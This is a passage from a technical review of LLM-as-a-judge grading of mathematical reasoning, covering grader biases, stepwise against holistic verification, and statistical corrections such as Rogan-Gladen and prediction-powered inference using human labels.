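When shown the reasoning, the weak grader passed nearly everything, while the two stronger ones rejected more answers. Claude's agreement rate rose from 76% to 84%, but only because most answers were wrong. It became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, because it now rejected almost half of the right ones.

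Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Calculation to Adjudication*, predicted 70% to 75% of graders' verdicts on mathematics solutions from word choice or grammatical patterns alone. Their conclusion that graders largely ignore the reasoning goes too far, because better models may have a recognisable style and are also right more often. Even a perfect grader's verdicts would then be partly predictable from style. Predicting the grader's errors from style would be a fairer test.

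### A right answer can excuse wrong steps

*BiasScope* (2026) describes how this bias toward the conclusion leads a grader to overrate flawed reasoning with a right answer and underrate valid reasoning with a wrong one. In the walking example, the correct "no" could keep the grader from penalizing the 450 km error, and a slip in the last line could lower the grades of four sound steps.

When the 2026 models in Lukassen and colleagues' study compared a sound solution with a broken one, and both had the right answer, they overlooked the broken reasoning in only 2 to 10 of 100 cases. Sun and colleagues' answer-changing test suggests that the final answer has a stronger effect on grades, but it used only flawed solutions that the graders had already passed. Its graders also saw one solution at a time, so they had no sound version to compare with the broken one. Grading one solution at a time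 is closer to normal use, and researchers can adapt the test by changing only the final answer and checking whether the grades of the earlier steps change.

### Lenient and strict graders

A grader can also be consistently too generous or too harsh. *BLUEX v2* (Santos, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) graded models' answers to open questions from Brazilian university entrance exams. Its grader, Sabiá-4, checked each answer against yes-or-no criteria it had derived from the official answers. Sabiá-4 agreed with one human reviewer on 89.5% of 200 criteria and with another on 87.0%, while the reviewers agreed with each other on 94.5%. The grader's most common error was to mark a criterion as met when people did not.

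Santos and colleagues consider it better for a grader to be too lenient than too strict when ranking models. That is reasonable if the grader is equally lenient to all of them, but a grader that accepts vague answers favors models that write vaguely. When filtering decompositions, leniency may well be the worse error because it lets flawed ones through.

In *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the opposite error. People checked 240 model-written proofs that Gemini 2.5 Pro had graded. Agreement was high, and the researchers attribute the disagreements to the grader's strictness. For example, it rejected proofs that correctly used an unfamiliar, nontrivial theorem as incomplete because they did not start from first principles.

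Guo and colleagues say that the grader was able to judge these proofs, but a grader that can't verify a theorem might reject it in the same way. A rubric listing the results a proof may cite would help distinguish these explanations. If the grader still rejected correct uses of a listed theorem, it probably couldn't judge the proofs.

Murugaboopathy and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini graded more harshly than the experts, calling about 83% of the steps sound when the experts' figure was 91%. The experts' figure is conservative because the study counts steps labelled neutral as unsound.

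### Hard problems are hard to grade

Stephan and colleagues gave graders two solutions to a problem and asked whether both, one or neither was correct. The best grader overall, Llama 3.1 70B, was right on 90% of grade-school problems, 74% of multiple-choice algebra problems and 61% of competition problems. All the graders were least accurate when both solutions were wrong. The problem-solving performance of the grader and the two solution writers explained at least 85% of the variation in grading accuracy for each of the four graders analysed.

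When a grader can't follow the mathematics, it seems to rely on how competent the writer appears. Stephan and colleagues examined pairs of solutions in which exactly one was correct. Some graders' accuracy approached 100% when the stronger model had written the correct solution, but accuracy was often below 20% when the weaker model had. This bias helps a grader identify the better model overall, which all the large graders did consistently. Success at ranking models is therefore weak evidence that a grader can judge individual decompositions.

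Those problems would be much easier for current models, but the same difficulty appears on harder material, such as the advanced proofs that Kong and colleagues collected. Researchers can check for it by having the grader attempt the problems, then comparing its sensitivity and specificity on the problems it solved and on those it didn't.

### How agreement of 0.83 can hide a real difference

A grader's bias does the most damage when the systems being compared differ in the feature that triggers it. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) illustrates this with simulated data. In its example, a student adds plain-writing rules to an AI tool that gives feedback on practice job interviews. The rules make the feedback better but shorter, and the student's grader rewards longer feedback.

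| | Plain version minus original, out of 25 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's scores for 60 sessions | −0.08 | −1.15 to 0.98 |
| Same scores corrected with human labels | +1.43 | 0.53 to 2.32 |

The true improvement was 1.5 points, but the grader's bias toward length cancelled nearly all of it. Yet the grader agreed well with the student, with an intraclass correlation of 0.83 on 15 labelled outputs from each version.

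Both figures can be right. Agreement is high when the grader tracks the large differences in quality between individual outputs, but the comparison depends only on the average gap between the two versions, which was small enough for a modest bias to hide. The same could happen if a new prompt made a model's decompositions sounder but shorter. Researchers should calculate the grader's average error separately for each system, since a bias that affects both equally cancels out.

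### What the remedies leave uncorrected

Having the grader compare each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes position bias. For typed decision models, this doubled the cost and changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points. But if the grader reverses its verdict when the order is swapped, the pair becomes a tie and any real preference is lost. This would have happened to 55% of the pairs in Awuni and colleagues' study. Swapping is of limited use within a decomposition because most steps depend on earlier ones.

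A grader from another family avoids the same-family preference, but different models share many other biases. Typed decision models and the 2026 language models tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts, and the prompts' effects on the two groups had a correlation of 0.95. Averaging several graders doesn't remove a bias they share. In Arawjo's second example, on real student essays, the averaged scores of six graders from six providers differed significantly between essay topics (*p* = 0.0002), but the human scores did not (*p* = 0.47). An unrelated grader is also a poor choice if it is much less capable.

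Hiding the final answer removes an obvious cue, but a capable grader can often work the answer out. In the walking example, anyone who knows the question and reads "350 km" can infer that the answer is "no". Hiding the answer also prevents the grader from checking whether the steps support it. The evidence that hiding the answer helps is indirect, so researchers who do it should test whether it changes the grades of flawed steps.

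A reference solution helps a grader with problems it couldn't solve alone, and it may reduce self-preference. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) found relatively little self-preference when graders of short answers were given the correct answer. But the BLUEX v2 grader was lenient even though its criteria came from official answers. A reference solution can also make a grader too strict with valid arguments that take a different route, and providing only the final answer could strengthen the tendency to excuse bad steps.

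Instructions to the grader don't reliably prevent bias. Lukassen and colleagues told every grader to ignore length, but the 2026 models still penalised padding. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that letting the grader reason first made it more robust to every bias tested, including length and order. But the 2026 models wrote a short explanation before each verdict, and tone and citations still swayed them.

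Murugaboopathy and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how its labels had differed from the experts' and had it grade new steps. The gap between the share of steps it judged sound and the experts' share fell from 7.8 to 0.9 percentage points, and false alarms halved. The feedback made the grader less strict but no better at separating sound steps from unsound ones when both kinds counted equally. Such feedback is sensible for a capable grader that is too strict. It fails when the grader can't follow the steps, and it can overcorrect a grader that is already well calibrated, so the researchers keep the new labels only if they come closer to the experts' rate on a fresh labelled sample.

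## Should a grader judge each step or the whole decomposition?

Having the grader give one verdict on the whole decomposition is a sensible default, especially if it can compare the decomposition with a reference solution. Judging each step separately catches more flaws but also rejects more sound decompositions. Telling the grader which kinds of flaw to look for may help more than having it judge each step separately.

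The table shows four designs, using the question of whether someone could walk 600 km in a week.

| Design | Question for the grader | The decomposition passes if |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict | Is this reasoning sound? | The answer is yes |
| One verdict per step | Does this step follow from the earlier ones? | Every step passes |
| One grader per kind of flaw | Is any calculation wrong? (Another grader looks for missing steps.) | Every grader passes it |
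| Comparison with a reference | Does this differ from the correct solution in a way that matters? | The grader finds no such difference |

### How step errors add up

Suppose a grader flags each sound step with probability *f*, and its errors are independent. It then flags a sound chain of *n* steps with probability

P(sound chain flagged) = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

A grader that judges each step separately might flag a chain whenever it flags any step. If it has a 5% false-alarm rate per step, and false alarms are independent, it flags 40% of sound 10-step chains and 64% of sound 20-step chains. To flag only 5% of sound 10-step chains, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% per step.

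False alarms also make the grader look better at finding flaws. Suppose one step in ten is flawed and the grader catches 70% of flawed steps. It flags 81% of the flawed chains, but in 11% of them it misses the flaw and flags a sound step instead. If every flawed chain contains exactly one flawed step, Youden's J for chains is

*J*(chain) = (1 − *f*)ⁿ⁻¹ × *J*(step)

In this example, J is 0.65 for steps and 0.41 for ten-step chains. Chains with several flaws are easier to catch because the grader has to detect only one flaw.

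In practice, false alarms tend to cluster within chains, so the grader flags fewer sound chains. The next table keeps the average false-alarm rate at 5% per step but lets it vary between chains, following a beta distribution.

| Correlation within a chain | Sound ten-step chains flagged |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% |
| 1 | 5% |

The grader correctly passes 95% of sound steps in every row, so agreement on steps doesn't measure how reliable it is on chains. Researchers should combine the step verdicts on the calibration set exactly as they will in the full run, then report sensitivity and specificity for whole chains. Mittal and Arike's results also suggest that assuming independent errors overestimates how often a grader flags sound chains. In their results, o4-mini flagged about 10% of sound steps and 40% of sound chains, while independent errors over 13 steps would lead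 it to flag 76% of sound chains. But the 40% figure came from a separate task in which the grader read the whole text at once.

Running the grader three times on each step and taking the majority verdict would cut a 5% false-alarm rate to 0.7% if the runs were independent. The grader would then flag only 7% of sound ten-step chains.

### Five graders for five kinds of flaw

Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, divided the grading by type of flaw instead of by step. Their benchmark, IneqMath, has 200 test problems commissioned from olympiad medallists. In each problem, a model must find the best constant in an inequality or choose the right relation between two expressions. These answers are easy to check, but a model can often guess them by trying a few numbers.

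One grader therefore checks the final answer and four others check the reasoning:

- The toy-case grader flags general conclusions that rest only on examples, such as *a* = *b* = *c*.
- The logical-gap grader flags unsupported claims, such as a statement that "a numerical check" confirms the minimum when the solution doesn't show the check.
- The approximation grader flags calculations with rounded values, such as 1.414 for √2.
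- The calculation grader copies out the arithmetic and writes code to check it.

A single general grader first judged all of this at once on 80 human-labelled solutions, and it agreed poorly with the labels. On the same set, the five specialised graders had an average F1 of 0.93.

The positive label must be "sound", though the paper doesn't state this. The calculation grader had a recall of 0.98 and a precision of 0.68. If "flawed" were the positive label, those figures would mean the grader flagged most solutions, but it passed 93% of them on the test set. With "sound" as positive, the published percentages give the following counts.

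| Grader | Accuracy | F1 | Sound solutions flagged | Flawed solutions passed | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 1.00 | 1.00 | None | None | 1.00 |
| Toy cases | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1 of 38 | 6 of 42 | 0.83 |
| Logical gaps | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 0.93 |
| Approximations | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1 of 41 | 2 of 39 | 0.92 |
| Calculations | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1 of 47 | 22 of 32 | 0.29 |

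The calculation grader passed more than two thirds of the solutions with wrong arithmetic. Its F1 was still 0.80, only slightly above the 0.75 that a grader would have scored by passing everything. The problem seems to be in how the grader copies expressions from the solution, rather than in the code that checks them. In one example, it copied only the first of seven expressions, so the code never checked the sum that was wrong.

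The result supports specialised graders, but the comparison was uneven. The 0.93 is an average over five separate criteria, whereas the general grader was scored on the combined verdict. The specialised graders also had detailed rules and worked examples, and Sheng and colleagues chose each one's model using the same labelled solutions. On logical gaps, the eight candidate models' accuracies ranged from 65% to 96%, so the choice made a large difference. Because the solutions were reused, the scores may fall on fresh ones, and some of the improvement probably comes from better instructions and model choice.

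### How much of the accuracy drop could be false alarms?

A solution counts as correct only if it passes all five graders. This rule lowered measured accuracy most, by 65.5 percentage points, for Grok 3 mini, which gave the right answer to 71.5% of the problems but passed all five graders on only 6.0%.

False alarms explain very little of this if the graders behaved as they did on the labelled set. There, each of the four reasoning graders wrongly flagged one of about 40 sound solutions. If those errors are independent, at least one grader flags about 9% of fully sound solutions. Since 6.0% of Grok 3 mini's solutions passed, at most 6.6% could then have been fully sound, and false alarms would account for about 0.6 of the 65.5 points. One error per grader is a weak basis for an estimate, but even with all four rates at the top of their 95% intervals, false alarms would account for only about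 four points.

The graders also passed 57% of the solutions in which another model, o3, had the right answer, compared with 8% for Grok 3 mini, so they clearly don't reject almost everything. Each flawed solution they pass makes measured accuracy too high.

The main uncertainty is whether the error rates carry over to the test set. The labelled solutions came from the development problems, some of which experts had considered too easy for the test. The fall also depends on a strict standard of proof, and a more lenient rubric would have produced a smaller fall even with an equally accurate grader. For example, the approximation grader must reject a solution that adds rounded decimals, even when the total is 2.774 and the solution only needs to show that it exceeds 1. The most common problem was logical gaps, which the grader found in 85% of solutions on average.

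A high pass rate from one specialised grader can also mislead. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered only 7% of the problems correctly, but the approximation grader passed all its solutions. The limit probably cut many solutions short, leaving little for the grader to flag.

### Whole proofs against single steps

*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin et al., 2025) compared whole-proof and stepwise grading on 429 competition proofs. Experts had scored the proofs from 0 to 7, and proofs counted as sound if they scored at least 6. In the stepwise design, the model GPT-OSS-120B divided each proof into steps and then judged each one with that step highlighted. A proof passed only if all its steps did. Both designs used a majority of five verdicts.

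The table treats "sound" as the positive label. The specificity and J figures are calculated from the published results.

| | Whole proof | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Sound proofs passed (sensitivity) | 79% | 36% |
| Flawed proofs flagged (specificity) | 92% | 99% |
| Passed proofs that were sound (precision) | 74% | 89% |
| Accuracy | 89% | 85% |
| Youden's J | 0.71 | 0.35 |

The stepwise grader rejected nearly two thirds of the sound proofs. For ten-step proofs, independent false alarms on just under 10% of steps would be enough to produce that rejection rate. Accuracy fell by only four points because about 78% of the proofs were flawed, so a stricter grader was usually right.

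Stepwise grading could still be better for some purposes. Out of 1,000 such proofs, the whole-proof grader would pass about 172 sound ones and 62 flawed ones, and the stepwise grader about 80 sound ones and nine flawed ones. Someone collecting clean examples might accept losing about half of the sound proofs the whole-proof grader would pass to avoid most of the flawed ones. But a stricter prompt can have a similar effect without splitting the proof. When prompted to demand rigorous justification of every step, the same model judged whole proofs with 95% precision and passed 26% of the sound ones.

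Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported the opposite result in *Right Is Not Enough*. They had two open models solve 204 competition problems, and graduate students in mathematics labelled the reasoning. Their grader, ParaStepVerifier, checks each step separately. It is given the problem and the whole solution, but must judge whether the step follows from what came before. It is also given a list of error types to look for: guessing, circular reasoning, mishandled inequalities and other logical fallacies.

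The researchers tested the steps and the list separately. The table gives F1 in per cent, with "flawed" as the positive label.

| Grader | One verdict | Steps only | Error types only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 52.9 | 57.6 | 66.7 | 74.3 |
| o1-mini | 60.8 | 68.6 | 65.2 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.8 | 71.6 | 77.1 | 82.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.9 | 73.7 | 82.8 | 83.4 |

For three of the four graders, providing a list of error types helped more than splitting the solution. Once the graders had the list, splitting added 5.6 to 7.6 points for the three weaker ones but only 0.6 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored highest when graders gave one verdict on the whole solution.

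These F1 scores reward strictness because most of the solutions were flawed. The published figures imply that a grader that flagged every solution without reading it would have scored between 74% and 79%. QwQ-32B's rise from 53% to 74% therefore brought it only to about that level. On the 62 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the scores are consistent with every solution being flawed, in which case a grader could not lose points for false alarms.

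One subset of 56 solutions, 26 of them flawed, gives better evidence that the method improved judgment. The published scores are enough to calculate Gemini 2.0 Flash's counts on it.

| Design | Flawed solutions caught, of 26 | Sound solutions flagged, of 30 | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 16 | 9 | 0.32 |
| Steps only | 16 | 11 | 0.25 |
| Error types only | 22 | 12 | 0.45 |
| Both | 22 | 10 | 0.51 |

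The list helped the grader catch six more flawed solutions, but splitting didn't help it catch any more. The last two rows differ by only two false alarms, too few to show that splitting helped.

Guo and colleagues also report that splitting helped most on long solutions. With the error types supplied in both designs, it raised QwQ-32B's F1 from 67% to 86% on solutions with more than nine steps. But those scores could come from as few as four flawed solutions, so they are weak evidence about long solutions. Cost is a stronger argument for the method. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the full method cost \$0.97 and scored about the same as a single verdict from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which cost \$9.32.

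### Comparing with a reference solution

A reference solution gives the grader an example of correct reasoning, so it doesn't have to solve the problem alone. In the walking example, the correct solution includes the hours walked per day, so the grader could check whether the text does too.

*Rethinking LLM Judges*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, compared grading strategies on two sets of competition mathematics with human grades. The most reliable strategy was to have the grader compare the student's solution directly with the reference in a single call. It was among the top three strategies on all five models and had the highest correlation with human grades on three of them. More elaborate methods, including a debate between models and a chain of verification questions, consistently did worse than simpler ones. Letting the grader reason freely often made its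 grades less consistent, while giving its reasoning a fixed structure often improved agreement with people.

Because the study measured correlation, the best strategy for ranking solutions might not be the best for passing or flagging them.

A later study on the same kind of material, *Mixture of Graders*, compared 13 strategies and found that comparison with a reference was best on average, but that another strategy was best on 76% of individual problems. This is weak evidence for varying the strategy by problem, because the figure would be 92% if all 13 were equally good and the winner on each problem were random. The better evidence is that a small model trained on human labels to choose a strategy for each problem reduced squared error by up to 27.8%. The model used only the problem and the reference, not the student's solution.

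Mahdavi and colleagues found that marking schemes, which list what earns or loses points, helped in some tests but not in others. On the 429 proofs, a scheme raised J from about 0.51 to 0.69 for the weaker Qwen3-30B and from 0.71 to 0.74 for GPT-OSS-120B. On another set of 204 proofs, it made almost no difference for either model. They concluded that the overall gain was not substantial.

A reference also doesn't guarantee a reliable verdict on hard problems. GPT-5 graded 48 flawed proofs that a weaker model had written for two olympiad problems, and it passed seven. Neither a reference solution nor a majority of five verdicts fixed this. In more recent tests, Ospanov and colleagues evaluated 20 models, including in a setting with both a reference solution and a marking scheme. None of the models agreed with the two expert annotators as closely as the annotators agreed with each other (weighted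 kappa of 0.76).

The quality of the marking scheme matters too. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes how the evaluation platform MathArena has a model write a detailed scheme from several reference solutions. Small wording problems often misled the graders and were a major source of disagreement with human grades. The platform then uses three graders and takes the lowest score if all three are within one point, because graders tend to be too generous. This rule makes sense for lenient graders, but it would make strict ones stricter, as requiring every step to pass does.

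### Why the results differ

Much of the conflict between the two stepwise studies comes from how they scored graders. Splitting seems to have made graders stricter in both. Guo and colleagues measured F1 for flawed solutions in a set where most were flawed, which favoured stricter graders, while Mahdavi and colleagues measured F1 for sound proofs, which penalised them. J would make the two studies easier to compare, but only Mahdavi and colleagues report enough to calculate it for the full test set.

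The type of flaw also matters. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* compared splitting the answer into claims, splitting the reference into claims, and giving one overall verdict. It created incomplete answers by keeping half of each reference answer, then measured how often graders recognised them as incomplete.

| Grader | Answer split into claims | One verdict | Reference split into claims |
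|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56% | 70% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 16% | 47% | 87% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 13% | 46% | 75% |

Splitting the answer was the worst method here, but it was at least as accurate as a single verdict when the answers contained common misconceptions. By analogy, splitting the text should help a grader find the 450 km error in the walking example, and splitting the reference should help it notice that the hours per day are missing. The labelling standard also matters, since splitting the answer did slightly better than a single verdict on 60 answers that the researcher labelled more leniently for completeness.

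A grader may also miss errors in a derivation when it considers the parts separately. *SESSE* (2026) replaces a single verdict on a pair of answers with a set of narrower questions. For capable graders, its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of a single verdict with reasoning. It did worse on reasoning and code, which the paper attributes to the questions' inability to capture whether a derivation is correct from beginning to end. With ten questions, the method needed about 282 model calls per comparison, although capable graders did just as well with two.

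Gains that seem to come from splitting the judgment can come from human labels instead. The questions in *SESSE* came from the grader's errors on a development set. The error types in ParaStepVerifier were the categories the annotators had used, so the grader had a list of what the annotators were looking for. For a fair comparison, the grader that returns one verdict needs the same information, as in Guo and colleagues' "error types only" condition.

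Training on labels has an even larger effect. When Mahdavi and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B on human verdicts, its F1 for grading whole proofs, without splitting them, rose from 37% to 69% on the set of 204 proofs. The choice of prompt made a large difference before training, but the two prompts they compared gave similar results afterwards. On a separate test using problems with known answers, the share of passed solutions with the right answer rose only from 60% to 63%. The researchers suspect that the model mostly learned to recognise poor justification and to be suitably strict, not to follow the mathematics better.

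Graders can also match labels by using shortcuts. In another set of proofs, a rule accepted a proof only if it contained three hyphens in a row and the problem did not mention a triangle. It was right 65% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. A design that does well on one labelled set may therefore have learned features specific to that set.

Weaker graders have more to gain from help. Splitting helped the weaker models most in Guo and colleagues' study, and the marking scheme helped Qwen3-30B more than GPT-OSS-120B. Current models are much stronger than any of these, so splitting may help them less on ordinary problems, though it could still be worthwhile on problems at the limit of their ability.

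Splitting a solution poorly can undo the benefit of grading each step, because very small steps bring more false alarms unless they are easier to judge. ParaStepVerifier merges very short fragments and shows the grader the rest of the solution, which should reduce misunderstandings. Specialised graders don't produce more verdicts as solutions get longer, but their criteria can leave gaps. In IneqMath, the calculation grader ignores algebra with variables and the logical-gap grader looks for missing justification, so both could miss a sign error in an algebraic step.

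Researchers can compare a stepwise grader with one that judges the whole decomposition by running both on their own calibration set, with the same model, rubric, examples and reference solution. Both graders should also get a similar number of calls. If the stepwise grader uses ten calls for a ten-step chain, it should be compared with a vote over about ten verdicts on the whole decomposition. Even if the stepwise grader does worse, its verdicts can still help show a human reviewer where to look.

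## How can human labels correct scores given at scale?

People can label a small random sample of the decompositions in a run, and researchers can use those labels to remove the grader's average error from the overall result. The best default is to start from the human labels and use the grader's scores to make the estimate more precise. A grader that is no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of labels needed for a given precision. To compare two models safely, researchers need labelled decompositions from both.

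### Why the raw pass rate is wrong

The raw pass rate is the share of decompositions that the grader passes. It combines the sound ones that the grader rightly passes with the flawed ones that it misses:

raw pass rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

The true rate is the share of decompositions that are sound. A grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 passes 90% of the sound decompositions and 30% of the flawed ones. If the true rate is 50%, the grader passes 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 60%, of all decompositions.

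| True rate | Raw pass rate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | +26 points |
| 50% | 60% | +10 points |
| 75% | 75% | None |
| 90% | 84% | −6 points |

This grader makes weak models look better than they are and strong models look worse. Grading more decompositions doesn't correct this. With 1,000 of them, the usual 95% interval around a raw pass rate of 60% runs from 57% to 63%, which excludes the true rate of 50%. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee and colleagues simulated a grader with the same error rates. Intervals around the raw pass rate almost never contained the true rate, except at the few true rates where misses and false alarms roughly cancel.

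### Reversing the grader's errors

Solving the equation for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (raw pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For a raw pass rate of 60%, the corrected pass rate is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6, or 50%. The denominator is Youden's J, and dividing by it turns an error of one percentage point in the numerator into an error of about 1.7 points in the result.

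Researchers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from the calibration set, and this causes most of the uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² × *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + *t*² × *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / *J*²

Here *p* is the raw pass rate, *t* the corrected rate, *q*₁ the sensitivity and *q*₀ the specificity. The run has *n* graded decompositions, and the calibration set has *m*₁ sound and *m*₀ flawed ones. With 50 sound and 50 flawed decompositions in the calibration set and an unlimited number of graded ones in the run, the first term disappears and the variance is (0.25 × 0.21/50 + 0.25 × 0.09/50) / 0.36, or about 0.0042. The 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of the variance on either side of the corrected rate, which gives 50% plus or minus 12.7 points. The paper recommends a small-sample adjustment that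 widens the margin to 13.2 points.

If the run had only 1,000 decompositions, the interval would be ±13.6 points, so grading more decompositions with the model would hardly narrow it. More human labels would narrow it, but which kind helps most depends on the true rate.

| Calibration set | True rate 50% | True rate 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 sound, 50 flawed | ±12.7 points | ±12.7 points |
| 100 sound, 50 flawed | ±11.7 points | ±9.1 points |
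| 50 sound, 100 flawed | ±10.2 points | ±12.6 points |

When half the decompositions are sound, labelling extra flawed ones helps more than labelling extra sound ones, because an estimate of a specificity of 0.7 varies more from sample to sample than an estimate of a sensitivity of 0.9. But when 90% are sound, the grader's behaviour on flawed ones affects only a tenth of the run, so labelling more of them makes almost no difference. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set first, such as ten of each kind, and using the grader's error rates on it to decide how to split the labels between sound and flawed decompositions. In their simulations, this produced shorter intervals than an even split.

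That advice assumes researchers can obtain flawed items when they want them. Finding naturally flawed items takes a lot of work when flaws are rare, and items with planted flaws may give a different specificity than natural ones.

The correction can also give a less precise estimate than the human labels would alone. If researchers drew 100 decompositions at random and reported the share that people passed, the interval at a true rate of 50% would be ±9.8 points. Using the same labels to correct this grader's pass rate gives ±12.7. Lee and colleagues calculated that, if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 for the correction to beat human labels alone, even in the most favourable case, when half the items are sound. If both are 0.9, the correction is better only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%.

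None of the seven graders tested in the paper was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot replies. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval, so whether a grader is accurate enough also depends on the task.

### Starting from the human labels

Prediction-powered inference takes the human-labelled average and adjusts it with the grader's scores:

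estimate = human pass rate in the sample + *w* × (grader's pass rate on the rest of the run − grader's pass rate in the sample)

Suppose people label 100 decompositions drawn at random from 10,000 and pass 46. The grader passes 57 of the same 100, but 60% of the rest. The sample seems slightly worse than the run as a whole, so the human figure should go up a little. With a weight *w* of 0.6, the estimate is 46 + 0.6 × (60 − 57), or about 48%. The grader's leniency cancels out because it raises both pass rates in the brackets.

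The original method uses a weight of 1. A refinement called PPI++ chooses the weight that makes the estimate most precise. When the run is much larger than the sample, the best weight is

*w* = *t*(1 − *t*) × *J* / (*p*(1 − *p*))

Fiedler shows that the Rogan-Gladen correction fits the same formula with a weight of 1/*J*. The methods therefore differ only in how much they adjust the estimate when the grader's pass rate in the sample differs from its pass rate elsewhere. The table compares them for 100 random labels, a true rate of 50% and a very large run. The poor grader's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.6.

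| Method | Weight, grader with 0.9 and 0.7 | 95% interval | Weight, poor grader | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | ±9.8 points | 0 | ±9.8 points |
| PPI++ | 0.63 | ±7.7 points | 0.2 | ±9.6 points |
| Original method | 1 | ±8.5 points | 1 | ±12.4 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.67 | ±12.7 points | 5 | ±48 points |

As a grader approaches chance, *J* and the PPI++ weight both approach zero, so the estimate comes to depend on the human labels alone. The Rogan-Gladen weight instead grows without limit. For the poor grader, it multiplies every random difference between the sample and the run by five.

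Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this ranking holds generally in large samples. For yes-or-no labels, no method that makes the same assumptions is more precise than PPI++ with the best weight. The original method is the next most precise, and Rogan-Gladen is the least precise of the three unless the grader is perfect. In simulations with 2,000 items and graders like the poor one, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

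Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as graders and 10% of the votes as the calibration set. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 0.27 to 0.30 wide on average, while those from Rogan-Gladen were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, too wide to be useful. They don't report intervals for the human votes alone, but the textbook formula gives widths of about 0.23 to 0.26 for 41 to 49 labels, so the graders, whose J was only 0.14 to 0.46, probably added nothing.

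*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the grader's error rates into a maximum-likelihood estimate, with a version for graders whose error rates vary across the data. Chen and colleagues show that ordinary maximum likelihood is as precise as PPI++ in large samples, so any improvement would have to come from extra information, such as a known limit on the grader's error rates.

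### When the labelled sample is not random

Prediction-powered inference needs a calibration set drawn at random from the run. Suppose researchers add flawed decompositions to the calibration set until 25% of it is sound, compared with 50% of the run. The grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 then passes 45% of the calibration set and 60% of the run. The original method adds this 15-point difference to the 25% and estimates that 40% of the run is sound, which is ten points too low. PPI++ gives the difference less weight, so its estimate is even lower, at about 32%.

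The Rogan-Gladen correction gives 25 + 15/0.6, or 50%, which is right. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. It requires the grader's sensitivity and specificity to be the same in both sets, but the share of sound items can differ. Researchers with a deliberately unbalanced calibration set can therefore use Rogan-Gladen, or weight the items to match the run and use a version of PPI++ that accounts for the weights. If the calibration set is a random sample, PPI++ is the better choice.

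### Correcting scores on a scale

Rogan-Gladen is designed for labels, but prediction-powered inference also works for average scores, such as coverage rated from 0 to 4. With a single weight, each point on the grader's scale counts as the same number of human points. If that is wrong, researchers can instead calculate the average human score for each grader score.

Suppose a grader gives 80% of decompositions a 4 and the rest a 3, for an average of 3.8, or 95% of the maximum. In a random labelled sample, people give an average of 3.6 to those the grader scored 4 and 2.4 to those it scored 3. The corrected average is 0.8 × 3.6 + 0.2 × 2.4, or 3.36, which is 84% of the maximum. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, this approach gave narrower intervals than PPI++ when the grader's scale did not match the human one. It needs enough human labels at each grader score, so researchers may have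 to merge rare scores.

### How many labels can a grader save?

When half the decompositions are sound and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the methods need roughly these numbers of labels:

| Target for the 95% interval | Human labels alone | PPI++ | Rogan-Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 96 | 60 | 160 |
| ±5 points | 384 | 240 | 640 |
| ±3 points | 1,070 | 670 | 1,780 |

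Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each system under test and sets 15 as the absolute minimum. These minimums help keep the method stable, but with 30 labels the PPI++ interval in this example would still be about ±14 points.

The saving depends on the squared correlation *ρ*² between the human and grader labels, which is 0.375 here. With *m* labels and *N* decompositions in total, the labels are worth as much as

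*m* / (1 − *ρ*²(1 − *m*/*N*))

labels used alone. For 100 labels in a run of 1,000, this is about 151. Arawjo considers a grader worth the trouble if *ρ*² is at least 0.4, and not worth it below 0.2.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that human labels can become at most 1/(1 − *ρ*²) times as valuable, however many items the grader labels. If the grader's agreement rate with people is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's score, *ρ*² cannot exceed one half, so the grader can at most double the value of the labels. This limit applies to every unbiased method that uses randomly chosen labels and treats the grader as a black box.

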